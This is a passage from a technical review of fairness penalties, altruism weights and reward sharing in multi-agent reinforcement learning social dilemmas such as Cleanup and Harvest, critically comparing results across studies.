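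Mohamed and colleagues also changed what the agents compare. Smoothed rewards only look backwards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off even if it is about to eat. They added a forecast, which uses the network that each PPO agent already has for estimating its future reward. To judge agent j, an agent feeds j's next observation into its own network and computes

xⱼ = eⱼ + [(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)] γV(oⱼ′),

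where eⱼ is j's estimated smoothed reward, oⱼ′ is j's next observation, and V is the network's estimate of future reward. The agent computes the same quantity for itself, and the fairness formula compares these values instead of the smoothed rewards.

In the earlier Cleanup example, two agents swap jobs every 200 steps. Here γ = 0.99 and γλ = 0.975, and the network is assumed to predict future apples correctly but leave out future penalties. Just before a swap, the eater has a smoothed reward of about 8 and the cleaner has almost 0. The forecast adds about 7 for the cleaner, which will soon eat, and about 1 for the eater, which will soon clean, so the gap between them shrinks from about 8 to about 2.

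Halfway through a shift, however, the forecast widens the gap from about 7 to about 10, because the eater still has 100 steps of eating ahead while the cleaner has to wait 100 steps for its turn. The forecast therefore helps most when the cleaner will eat soon. It adds nothing for cleaning itself, and it would do little for an agent that cleans permanently.

### Who cleans and who eats

With estimated rewards and the forecast, five agents in Cleanup earned a collective return of 1,353, compared with 964 under the 2018 penalty. The poorest agent earned 252 instead of 96. Each agent ate roughly a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51 per cent of the cleaning, compared with an equal share of 40 per cent. In the eight other methods that Mohamed and colleagues compared, the two poorest agents did between 71 and 100 per cent of the cleaning. One of those methods, which rewarded agents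 for others' success, produced a collective return of 1,530, but its poorest agent earned nothing.

Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards themselves were the obstacle, because they made a cleaner look further behind than it really was. The forecast does seem to matter with five agents, since adding it to the estimated rewards doubled the return. But the results for other group sizes complicate this explanation:

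| Agents in Cleanup | True rewards, no forecast | Estimated rewards, no forecast | Estimated rewards with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 820 (α = 0, β = 0.03) | – | 664 (α = 0, β = 0.03) |
| 7 | 345 (α = 0, β = 0.03) | 1,069 (α = 0.003, β = 0.1) | 1,006 (α = 0.003, β = 0.1) |

With three agents and identical weights, the 2018 penalty had the higher average, although the intervals overlap. With seven agents, those that estimated the rewards did just as well without the forecast. The agents without the forecast differed from the 2018 agents only in that they estimated the rewards, started the penalty later and had larger weights. The estimates, the larger weights or both may have helped. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the best version of each method and did not isolate the causes. A fairer test would give both methods the same weights and also combine the true rewards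 with the forecast, a combination the paper reports only for agents with a restricted view.

The new method did not work well in Harvest. With estimated rewards and the forecast, the group earned 271, somewhat more than the 211 of ordinary PPO agents, but its poorest agent earned only 0.3, compared with 28. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents that had no information about the others and only rescaled each agent's own rewards. This group earned 302, and its poorest agent earned 31. The small rise in the group's return under the new method is therefore not evidence that fairness helped.

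In the results so far, the estimates change the reward, so an agent loses reward by being ahead. Mohamed and colleagues also tried leaving the reward alone and using the estimates only to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. For inequity aversion this worked poorly, scoring 590 in Cleanup and 0 in Escape Room. With this method, being ahead changes how much weight the agent gives to its own and others' results, but it carries no lasting penalty that the agent can learn to avoid.

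### Unfairness from one episode to the next

In Escape Room, even the successful groups settled into fixed roles, with the same three agents losing 1 in every episode while the other two gained 10. The formula cannot correct this because the smoothed rewards reset at the start of each episode.

Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger, a running average of everyone's estimated returns over roughly the last 100 episodes. An agent that has been ahead then gets less learning reward from its gains. When groups of five agents used the ledger with estimated rewards and inequity aversion, the poorest agent went from losing 1 per episode to gaining about 1.27, and the agents shared the role that loses reward in all eight runs.

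The total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. In the five-agent game, each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35 per cent of the time. If they chose independently, exactly three would pull together 18 per cent of the time (10 × 0.35³ × 0.65²), which matches the observed rate. In a separate test, replacing the estimates with a shared ledger of true returns did not help, so better information about past unfairness would probably not recover the loss.

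Estimated rewards can also be wrong because agents value things differently. In one Cleanup experiment, an apple gave two of the five agents a reward of 2 and the other three a reward of 1, but each agent estimated the others' rewards using its own value. The poorest agent earned 224 with estimates and the forecast, and 117 with the 2018 penalty. But even agents that knew the true rewards did not divide the apples according to their value, so the experiment could not show how much harm the wrong estimates might do.

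### When agents see only part of the map

In the main experiments, every agent saw the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also tested a 15-by-15 window, the size that Hughes and colleagues used. They retuned the agents and trained them for 7 million steps instead of 5 million. The results in Cleanup for agents without memory were:

| Rewards used in the penalty | Without forecast | With forecast |
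|---|---|---|
| True | 573 | 0 |
| Estimated | 111 | 0 |

The reward estimates remained accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, but the forecasts were poor and caused the collapse. An agent's network has learned to predict the future from its own surroundings, but now it has to predict another agent's future from a small window on a different part of the map. An agent that spends its time in the field, for example, has little experience of what follows from a view of the river. Poor forecasts make gaps appear where there are none, and the agent then gives up reward to close them.

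Giving the agents a memory brought their return with estimates and the forecast back to about 400, still far below the 1,353 they earned with a full view. The 2018 penalty's return of 573 is also well below the 964 it reached with a full view, although the longer training and new settings make the comparison inexact. The forecast therefore helps when agents see everything but hurts under the restricted view used in the original test.

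### Other weights and other reruns

Several smaller studies support the conclusion that the penalty works only under certain conditions. *Balancing of personal and group goals for agents using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhabinets, 2022) tested a simpler penalty for being ahead on three PPO agents. When an agent had eaten at least 10 per cent and at least 10 apples more than the others' average, the reward for its next apple was reduced by either 0.5 or 0.8, so eating always remained worthwhile.

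| Reduction | Apples eaten in Cleanup | Variation between agents in Cleanup | Apples eaten in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | 0.56 | 206 |
| 0.5 | 517 | 0.51 | 204 |
| 0.8 | 418 | 0.11 | 234 |

The variation is the standard deviation of the agents' totals divided by their mean. In Cleanup, the larger penalty made the agents much more equal, but only one of the three ever cleaned. The other two closed the gap by eating less, so the group ate about a fifth fewer apples. The comparison somewhat favours the agents without a penalty, because their results varied widely and Zhabinets reports the best of three runs.

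*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports a test of two agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The cleaning beam failed half the time. In Cleanup, self-interested pairs earned 0.12 per step and inequity-averse pairs earned 0.14, with large differences between runs. Both inequity-averse agents cleaned regularly in two of ten runs, while only one agent did in every self-interested pair. In Harvest, the return was 0.49 without the penalty and 0.43 with it, but each method was run only once. The paper does not give the weights, and it describes the penalty as comparing rewards from the previous step. If the agents did exactly that, they lacked the smoothing that the 2018 method relies on.

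In other tasks, the best weight can be negative. *Inequity aversion reduces travel time in the traffic light control problem* (2023) reports a search that allowed negative weights. When only the weight on being ahead was used, the best β was 0.4. When only the weight on being behind was used, the best α was −0.2, which gives an agent a bonus for being behind. Traffic control differs a great deal from Cleanup and Harvest, but the result suggests that the usual positive weights may not suit every task.

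None of these studies systematically varies the smoothing, even though it can matter as much as the weights. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* uses inequity aversion as a comparison method in Cleanup, with α = 0, β = 0.05 and λ = 0.95. If γ is 0.99, the effective β is 0.05/(1 − 0.9405), or about 0.84. An apple is then worth 0.16 to an agent that stays ahead of all the others, compared with −1 at the smoothing that Wang and colleagues used. Mohamed and colleagues do not report their smoothing value, so it is impossible to tell how much weaker the effect of their β of 0.03 was than that of the 0.05 used in 2018.

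### Why the Harvest results conflict

In 2018, aversion to being behind raised the return in Harvest substantially, even after subtracting the fines. The smaller studies do not test this finding well. Zhabinets penalised only being ahead and gave the agents no fining beam, and in 2018 aversion to being ahead helped only slightly in Harvest. The test with two agents had a beam but did not report its weights. That leaves the experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, which differs from the original in many ways:

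| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | A3C, 24 copies of the game | PPO, 8 copies of the game |
| Number of agents | 5 | 7 |
| View | 15-by-15 window | Whole map |
| Others' smoothed rewards | Agents observe them | Only the penalty uses them |
| Agents with the penalty | One or more | All |
| Training | Length not stated in the text | 5 million steps |
| Runs where an agent never learns to eat | Discarded | Kept |

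The most important difference may be in what agents observe. In 2018, each agent observed everyone's smoothed reward, so it could learn to fire when another agent was ahead. In 2026, the policy had no memory and received only a picture of the map, in which all the other agents had the same colour, so it could not tell which of them had been eating the most. Its penalty depended on information it could not see, and its fines would tend to hit whoever was nearby. This would matter less in Cleanup, where an agent's position in the river or the field is a good clue to how much it has been earning. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would explain why the penalty worked in one game and failed in the other.

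The treatment of failed runs could also explain much of the gap. If most of the 2026 groups ended near zero because their agents had stopped eating, Hughes and colleagues' rule for discarding runs would have excluded those groups. The original average would then measure how well the penalty works when agents keep eating, while the new one would also include the runs in which they stop.

Group size probably also contributes, because a crowded map gives agents more chances to hit one another, whatever their social preferences. When Mohamed and colleagues increased the group in Harvest from seven to nine, the average with the 2018 penalty fell to −12,818. The version with estimates and the forecast fell to −5,735, and several methods without inequity aversion also ended far below zero.

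PPO alone seems a less likely explanation, because it can produce restraint in this game when the added reward is suitable. In the 2026 experiment, PPO agents that gained reward from one another's success earned 657 apples, about three times as many as ordinary PPO agents. Still, Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found that PPO could not succeed in Harvest without tuning, and the PPO agents that Zhabinets trained without a penalty peaked at 424 apples before falling to 206 as they learned to eat faster.

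Training time is harder to rule out. Five million steps is only 5,000 episodes, whereas Zhabinets trained for 80 million steps, and learning whom to fine may take longer than learning to eat. But when Mohamed and colleagues doubled training to 14 million steps for agents with memory and a restricted view, their own methods barely improved, and one inequity-averse version broke down into fights.

A rerun with five agents and the original weights would remove some of these differences, and the software already exists. Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques wrote an open version of both games, with help from several of the 2018 researchers. A modified copy by timf34, in *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, includes a command that trains five PPO agents in Harvest with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The copy includes no results for that experiment, and its documentation lists A3C as untested.

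## Taking the weights from human data, evolution or observed behaviour

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers tried various weights and kept the ones that worked best. *Inequity aversion reduces travel time in the traffic light control problem* recommends repeating this search for every new application. The search shows how well weights work for the group in a particular game, but it gives no reason to think that people have similar weights, or that agents with those weights would survive among selfish ones. Researchers who want to claim either have to get the weights another way.

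### A guilt weight from happiness ratings

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) set a penalty by estimating how bad people feel when their own decision turns out badly for someone else. They used records of 40 people who repeatedly chose between a certain payment and a lottery with equal chances of a high and a low payment. Sometimes a person chose only for themselves, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. The two had separate lottery draws, so one could win while the other lost. Every two to four rounds, people rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

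The guilt weight is how much more a person's happiness drops after a bad result for their partner when the person, rather than the partner, chose the lottery. Mehta and Shah estimate it at 1.118 points with a standard error of 7.39, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −13 to 16. The one-sided p-value is 0.44, so these data do not show that the weight is positive. Mehta and Shah acknowledge this and treat the estimate as a rough prior.

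The evidence for the effect is better than the evidence for its size. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026) reports the two original experiments, one outside a brain scanner and one inside. In both, people's happiness fell significantly more after a partner's bad result if they had made the choice themselves.

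The weight also depends on the rating scale. If people had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of 0.11. The weight is in points of happiness per bad result, but Mehta and Shah multiply it by an amount of payoff, and nothing in the data determines how much payoff a point of happiness is worth.

Mehta and Shah gave the weight to two PPO agents that take turns choosing for both over 20 rounds. If an agent chooses the lottery and its partner gets less than the lottery's average payoff, the agent loses 1.118 times the shortfall. This differs from Fehr and Schmidt's penalty for being ahead, as a lottery that pays 25 or 5 shows:

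| Chooser's payoff | Partner's payoff | Chooser's lead | Guilt penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 11.18 |
| 5 | 25 | −20 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 11.18 |

The chooser receives the same penalty when both agents do badly as when only the partner does, although the first outcome is perfectly equal. The average guilt penalty for choosing this lottery is 5.59, so the agent should prefer any certain payment above 9.41 to the lottery, which is worth 15 on average. A selfish, risk-averse agent could behave in exactly the same way.

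The agents trained with this weight chose the safe option almost as often as people did:

| Weight | Safe choices | Combined return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 45.9% | 18.4 |
| People choosing for two | 48.4% | – |

Mehta and Shah attribute the match to taking the scale from human data, not just to using a larger penalty. Their results don't support that distinction, because every increase in the weight brought the agents closer to people. If the trend from 1 to 1.118 continued, a weight of about 1.17 would match the human rate, and an ordinary search could have found it. They also trained each pair of agents only once, with the same random seed, so the difference between the results for the last two weights could be partly luck.

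The human rate is a doubtful measure of guilt. In the scanner experiment, Gädeke and colleagues found no difference between how often people chose the lottery for themselves alone and for both players (p = 0.82). In the other experiment, people chose it slightly more often for themselves alone. Much of the 48.4 per cent may therefore reflect ordinary caution about risk.

Gädeke and colleagues also compared several formulas for predicting happiness. The one closest to Fehr and Schmidt's, with separate terms for being ahead and being behind, explained 35 per cent of the variation in one experiment and 41 per cent in the other. Another formula had the same number of parameters but accounted for who had made the choice, which Fehr and Schmidt's does not, and it explained 37 and 43 per cent. The difference is small, but it suggests that people in this task minded having caused a loss more than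 they minded being ahead.

### Matching how people behave

Researchers can also choose the weights first and then use human data to check whether the agents behave like people. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a Google DeepMind team that included Hughes had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. For seven episodes, players had different colours and could see how much everyone had recently cleaned. For another seven, the other players all looked alike, and each person saw only their own contribution. People cleaned more and earned more when others could identify them.

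The team's agents compare how much they clean, not how much they earn. If c is an agent's smoothed record of cleaning and c̄ is the group's average, the agent receives an extra reward of

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0).

This formula has the same form as the fairness formula, but its weights have different effects. Here α penalises a free rider for cleaning less than the others, whereas in the 2018 version it penalises a cleaner for earning less, so a large α can produce cooperation in Cleanup. The team drew each agent's α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and its β from between 0.16 and 0.20, so that the agents would differ as people do. The cleaning record keeps 97 per cent of its value at each step. At α = 2.7, one act of cleaning can therefore reduce the total penalty on an agent that stays below average by up to 2.7/0.03 = 90 units, before discounting.

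Like the people, the agents cleaned more and earned more when they could identify one another. The design accounts for part of this match, because the team added heavy noise to the agents' information about others' cleaning in the anonymous condition. It is stronger evidence that both the people and the agents took turns cleaning, when they could have divided the river into territories. Groups that took turns more also tended to earn more. The formula has no term for turn-taking. The team suggests that turns are easier to discover by trial and error, since a player in the field can see a cleaner leave the river and then notice the apples becoming scarce.

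The team argues that the 2018 penalty would not reproduce the effect of anonymity, because the penalty depends on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them. That seems right for aversion to being ahead, the kind that worked in Cleanup, but an agent that uses fines needs to know which agent to fine.

These results support the claim that the agents resemble people in this game, but they don't show that people have an α of 2.7. Other weights might produce the same pattern, and the team says other motives could too. The rates of apple growth and pollution differed between the human and agent games, so the two can be compared only on the direction of the effects, not their size. The designer also has to tell the agents in advance that cleaning counts as a contribution. A penalty that compares rewards doesn't need this information, so it is easier to use in a new game.

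Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) also tried to get agents to take turns, in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*. In their game, two players choose between a large and a small reward, and neither gets anything if they choose the same one. In an earlier experiment, people learned to alternate within about 25 rounds. In the version where players commit to a choice in advance, ordinary learning agents reliably learned to alternate only with suitable settings and more than 100,000 rounds.

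Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla varied α and β and found that agents with α = 0.5 and β = 0 started taking turns much sooner. The penalty compares the sums of each agent's last two rewards, which stay equal if the agents alternate. It also gives the worse-off agent a reason to disrupt an unequal arrangement. Suppose the rewards are 4 and 1, and one agent always gets the 4. The other agent's total reward is then 1 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −2 per round. If it goes for the large reward too, both get nothing, but its total reward for that round rises to 0 − 0.5 × (4 − 1) = −1.5.

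The agents moved towards human behaviour but were still much slower than people, as the simulations ran for 10,000 rounds. The fairness score is also too high for some pairs. It divides the large rewards won by the agent with fewer by the number won by the other, but a pair that never gets the large reward scores a perfect 1. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla note that some pairs may block each other forever, so a high average could include pairs that failed completely.

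### Letting the extra reward evolve

Wang and colleagues gave each agent a small neural network that calculates its extra reward, and used a simulated form of natural selection to adjust the network. The extra reward is

u = v₁ max(W₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ max(W₂·f + b₂, 0),

where f is a list of the five agents' smoothed rewards, starting with the agent's own. W₁ and W₂ contain a weight for each entry in that list, and v₁, v₂, b₁ and b₂ are single numbers. Learning and selection work at different speeds. While it plays, an agent learns from the game's reward plus u. Over a much longer period, the program copies the networks that have done well and makes small random changes to them.

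In the first version, each agent in a population of 50 had its own reward network, and agents were selected by their own returns. Groups cooperated well only when the program matched cooperative agents with one another. The researchers chose how to measure cooperation for this matching. They used the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in Cleanup, and how far its return fell below the group's average in Harvest. An agent that was merely bad at finding apples would therefore have counted as cooperative in Harvest. Matching did not help agents without a reward network.

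The second version splits selection into two levels. The program keeps one population of policies and another of reward networks. For each episode it draws five policies and gives them all the same reward network. It then selects policies by what each agent earned, and reward networks by what the whole group earned. Because the policies differ in each episode, a reward network can't succeed merely by suiting one set of agents.

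With this arrangement, even groups with random partners did about as well as groups with the 2018 penalty. In Harvest, the agents in these groups also fined one another less than agents with separate reward networks did. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the smoothed rewards with the agents' predictions of their future rewards, but this generally gave worse and less stable results. The predictions are not useful until the agents have learned to make them well.

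The evolved rewards only loosely resemble inequity aversion. In Cleanup, either v₁ or v₂ ended up close to 0. Wang and colleagues take this to mean it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large but had opposite signs, which the researchers interpret as a more complex reward that kept agents from overusing the apples.

Wang and colleagues describe v₁ and v₂ as roughly a combination of the two inequity weights. But the network can detect that an agent is ahead only by subtracting the others' rewards from the agent's own, so W₁ or W₂ must contain both positive and negative weights. Wang and colleagues report that these weights were arbitrary but tended to be positive. If they are all positive, each max term can only grow when anyone earns more. The evolved reward then responds to how much the group earns, not to how equally the earnings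 are shared.

A made-up example shows how such a reward could help in Harvest. Let S be the sum of the five smoothed rewards, and suppose

u = max(S + 10, 0) − 2 max(S − 10, 0).

The extra reward rises from 10 to 20 as S goes from 0 to 10, then falls back to 10 at S = 20. Agents would gain from a moderate harvest and lose from a fast one, even if everyone ate the same amount. The fairness formula can't discourage a fast harvest in that case, because its penalty is zero whenever everyone overharvests equally.

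A reward network in the second version survives by raising the group's return, so it is justified on the same grounds as one found by an ordinary search, except that this search is automatic. Its success does not show that a fair-minded agent could survive among selfish ones, because all five agents in an episode share the same reward network. The first version tests this, and the result with random partners was unfavourable. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared reward network resembles a cultural norm, which can spread because the groups that hold it prosper, whether or not individuals do.

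### Working back from behaviour to weights

Researchers can also infer the weights from how agents behave. In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, Aslan Dizaji did this in a simulated economy where six agents gather materials, trade, build houses and pay taxes. Dizaji afterwards searched for the α between 0 and 5 and the β between 0 and 1 that best fitted each agent's rewards to the formula, and allowed both to change during the simulation. The agents did not learn from a fairness penalty.

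To build together, the agents had to agree on names for materials. When some agents taught others, both weights, α and β, were higher where agreement was greater. When they communicated as equals, β was lower where agreement was greater, and α was almost unrelated to it. Dizaji ran each setting only once and calls the results tentative.

A more basic problem is that the fit treats the reward at each step as the agent's smoothed reward minus the two penalties. Suppose an agent has a smoothed reward of 4 from earlier steps, the others are at 0, and it earns nothing at this step. The formula then requires 0 = 4 − 4β, so the best fit is a β as close to 1 as the search allows. The agent appears to feel strong guilt when it is only between rewards. Weights fitted this way partly measure when an agent receives rewards, so they aren't a reliable guide to its motives.

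A better method has to separate what an agent wants for itself from what it wants for others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agent i in a group of n acts on

Rᵢ = rᵢ + [θᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ rⱼ,

where r is each agent's private reward, the sum covers the other agents, and θᵢ is agent i's level of altruism. A selfish agent has a θ of 0 and a spiteful one has a negative θ. Unlike α and β, θ stays the same whether the agent is ahead or behind.

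The same behaviour can fit many combinations of private rewards and altruism. A cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague may want the colleague to succeed or may simply like passing onions. Watching the cook with a second colleague who gains nothing from onions helps to distinguish the two, because only a cook who likes passing them would carry on. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to determine its altruism exactly, if the agents' behaviour has settled into a particular kind of equilibrium.

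They tested the idea on simulated agents, using a method that tolerates imperfect play. An error of 1 means that the estimate of altruism is no better than a random guess:

| Test | One group observed | Several groups observed |
|---|---|---|
| Random three-player games | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Kitchen game with slightly spiteful cooks | 0.076 | 0.008 |

In the kitchen game, they used the inferred private rewards to build a partner with any chosen level of altruism, although the cooks they had observed were all selfish or slightly spiteful. A rival method failed to separate private rewards from altruism, and raising its partner's altruism setting did not help the cook and sometimes did harm. The simulated agents followed the assumed formula, so the tests show that their method can recover θ but not that people have a stable θ. To infer α and β separately, researchers would have to observe each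 agent both when it is ahead and when it is behind, because its behaviour while behind reveals little about its aversion to being ahead.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, applied a similar kind of inference to 300 people in the United States who played a kitchen game. A player on the easier side of the kitchen could spend time passing onions to a computer-controlled partner on the harder side. In the first round, Latino participants passed an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The reward functions inferred from each group's play reproduced this difference.

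Such a function can justify a claim that an agent resembles the average member of a group, but it is much less informative about individuals. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. People also shared more after a round in which their partner had helped them, so their behaviour changed within minutes.

Aversion to being ahead can also change with experience. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2024), 200 people played the ultimatum game as responders, then made decisions for someone else (the "Teacher"), and then played for themselves again. After each decision they made for the Teacher, they learned what the Teacher would have preferred. Those whose Teacher rejected all unequal offers later turned down more offers that favoured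 themselves, while those whose Teacher objected only to being behind did not. A model in which people infer the Teacher's α and β explained their learning better than one in which they learn a separate response to each offer. An α or β measured in the laboratory may therefore partly reflect the preferences of people the participant has recently spent time with.

An inferred weight may not carry over to new payoffs either. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) fitted measures of trust and inequity aversion to the play of agents built on large language models. Two agents with similar valuations acted alike and held back from their most profitable short-term moves, but when the difference was large, they switched abruptly to playing almost entirely for themselves. A weight fitted to play under similar valuations would therefore have badly mispredicted play under very different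 ones.

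## Comparing fairness with concern for others' welfare

The rewards that evolved in Wang and colleagues' experiments seemed to depend on how much the group earned, not on how evenly the agents shared it. Perhaps agents need only value what the others earn, without comparing rewards.

### Three alternatives to the fairness penalty

The simplest alternative is a shared group reward, where each of n agents learns from the average reward (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, regardless of who earned what. Using the total instead would not change which policy is best.

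A weighted sum lets agents care more about themselves. If r̄ is the average reward of the other agents, agent i learns from

uᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s) r̄,

where s is the weight on its own reward. An agent with s = 1 is selfish, and s = 1/n gives the group reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used this formula for pairs of agents and called those with s below 1 prosocial.

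Social value orientation comes from psychology and describes a preferred ratio between one's own reward and other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the ratio as an angle and penalise an agent for missing its target φ:

uᵢ = rᵢ − w |φ − arctan(r̄/rᵢ)|,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. At φ = 0° an agent wants all the reward for itself, at 45° it wants as much as the others' average, and at 90° it wants the others to have everything.

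The same name also covers a different formula. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) distinguishes this penalty from a version based on vector projection. Mohamed and colleagues use a projection-based formula, which adds a multiple of rᵢ cos φ + r̄ sin φ to the reward. This is a weighted sum, so an agent with φ = 45° gives equal weight to its own reward and the others' average, but gets no extra reward for making them equal.

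Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can end up with any of four sets of rewards. The table gives A's score for each set under each formula. The inequity-averse agent has α = 1 and β = 0.6, and the orientation penalty is 0.2 per degree.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Group reward | Weighted sum, s = 0.5 | Inequity aversion | Orientation of 45° | Orientation of 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −5 |
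| 6, 9, 9 | 8 | 7.5 | 3 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| 12, 5, 5 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| 0, 14, 14 | 9.3 | 7 | −14 | −9 | 0 |

The inequity-averse agent, A, prefers 4, 4, 4 to 6, 9, 9 because it dislikes being behind, even though all three agents are worse off. In a one-shot game with β below 1, aversion to being ahead can't make A prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone, so 12, 5, 5 still scores well. With smoothing it can, because the effective β can exceed 1. At an effective β of 2, A would value 12, 5, 5 at −2 and would again prefer 4 each.

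A weighted sum with s between 0 and 1 never ranks an outcome above one that is better for everybody, because more reward for any agent raises the score. The group reward has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how reward is divided. It favours 0, 14, 14, but would give the same score if A took all 28 and the others got nothing.

The 45° orientation ranks the four outcomes in the same order as inequity aversion. The 90° orientation depends only on proportions, although it sounds like pure generosity. It would therefore score 0, 1, 1 as highly as 0, 14, 14.

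### Free riders and risky cooperation

In the public goods game, where each token in the pot returns a to every player, an inequity-averse player contributes only if enough others do. A player with a weighted sum doesn't need to know what the others will do. Contributing a token changes the player's own payoff by a − 1 and raises everyone else's by a, so the score changes by

s(a − 1) + (1 − s)a = a − s.

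The player contributes whenever s is below a. Being the only cooperator therefore no longer deters the player, but this also makes it easy to exploit. With a = 0.5 and 20 tokens each, a player with s = 0.4 contributes everything even if the other three contribute nothing, and ends with 10 tokens while the others have 30 each.

Caring about others can also help when cooperation is risky but nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. In a Stag Hunt where two players who hunt together get 2 each, a player who hunts alone gets −1, and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does, a selfish player should hunt only if the chance that the partner hunts is at least 67 per cent. For a prosocial player with s = 0.5, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, because foraging might leave the partner to hunt alone. For an inequity-averse player with α = 1 and β = 0.6, it is still about 65 per cent, because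 guilt about abandoning the partner lowers the threshold but the prospect of being abandoned raises it again.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making just one of the two players prosocial makes joint hunting a more likely result of learning, and that player benefits too. In larger groups, a single prosocial agent helped a lot when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network. Even several made little difference in some other games, such as one where the least hard-working member determined everyone's payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer also recommend keeping s at 0.5 or above for a pair, so that an agent gives up reward only if its partner gains more than it loses. Such an agent would give up 1 unit of reward to fine someone 50 only if it expected the fine to improve later behaviour, whereas an agent averse to being behind may do so simply because the other is ahead.

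### How much reward agents need to share

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the largest s at which agents still cooperate fully. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) had defined this limit for one-shot games. Nobody can calculate it directly for Cleanup or Harvest, so they started with agents that had learned to be selfish in groups of seven. They then lowered s in steps and continued training until the group was close to its best performance.

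In Harvest the total rose from 208 at s = 0.46 to 540 at s = 0.29, and lowering s further did not help. The corresponding limit in Cleanup was s = 0.25. At these limits, with seven agents, an agent has to value an apple eaten by another agent at 40 per cent of one it eats itself in Harvest, and at 50 per cent in Cleanup. New groups trained at these limits did better in both games than groups trained on the full group reward.

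Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison in nine games. At a sharing level of 0.5, an agent values another agent's reward half as much as its own. At 1, it values both equally, which gives the group reward.

| Sharing level | Cleanup | Harvest, open map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

The Cleanup result agrees with the 50 per cent that Willis and colleagues found. In Harvest, however, half-sharing was enough in one study but clearly not in the other. The studies used different maps and training methods. Willis and colleagues trained their agents alone before adding others, which may have made restraint easier to learn.

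Even successful sharing left rewards in Harvest well below what was possible. A single agent alone on the map earned more than all seven cooperative agents combined. Willis and colleagues point out that with rewards split equally, every agent would earn more if one harvested alone while the other six waited in a corner.

They describe sharing as a contract under which agents actually hand over part of their rewards, which matters for fairness. After training in Cleanup, one agent cleaned full time and ate nothing, but it received a share of every apple. If the other six ate 100 apples each at s = 0.25, the cleaner would receive 75 and each eater would end up with 87.5. If sharing only changed the rewards agents learned from, they would behave the same way but the cleaner would have nothing.

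### Altruism and inequality

When altruism changes only what agents want, high totals often come with very unequal rewards. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing at a time and every agent in a population having the same target angle. They used Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. Guo and colleagues later tested the same penalty in their own versions. In this table, returns are group totals:

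| Target angle | Harvest, McKee | Equality in Harvest, McKee | Cleanup, McKee | Harvest, Guo | Cleanup, Guo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 80 | 0 |
| 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 68 | 51 |
| 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 255 | 1,411 |

Agents at 90° earned by far the most, but in McKee and colleagues' Harvest their equality score was only 0.29. A population would get this score if 29 per cent of its members shared everything equally and the rest had nothing. These agents all favoured the others' reward over their own, but some still had to eat the apples, so most held back and a few specialised in eating. Populations with mixed orientations avoided much of this inequality.

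Altruistic agents can also leave too much for each other. Guo and colleagues saw agents leave apples for one another that nobody then picked, and the return at 90° was 255, well below the 420 from a shared group reward.

Agents at 45° want to earn the same as the others. In Cleanup they earned almost nothing in one study and little in the other. Aversion to being ahead had worked well there in 2018, but the 45° penalty also applies to an agent that falls behind, which discourages cleaning. The poor results at 45° are limited evidence against fairness, because both teams chose the strength of the penalty by testing altruistic agents and then kept it for the other angles. A different strength might have suited the 45° agents better.

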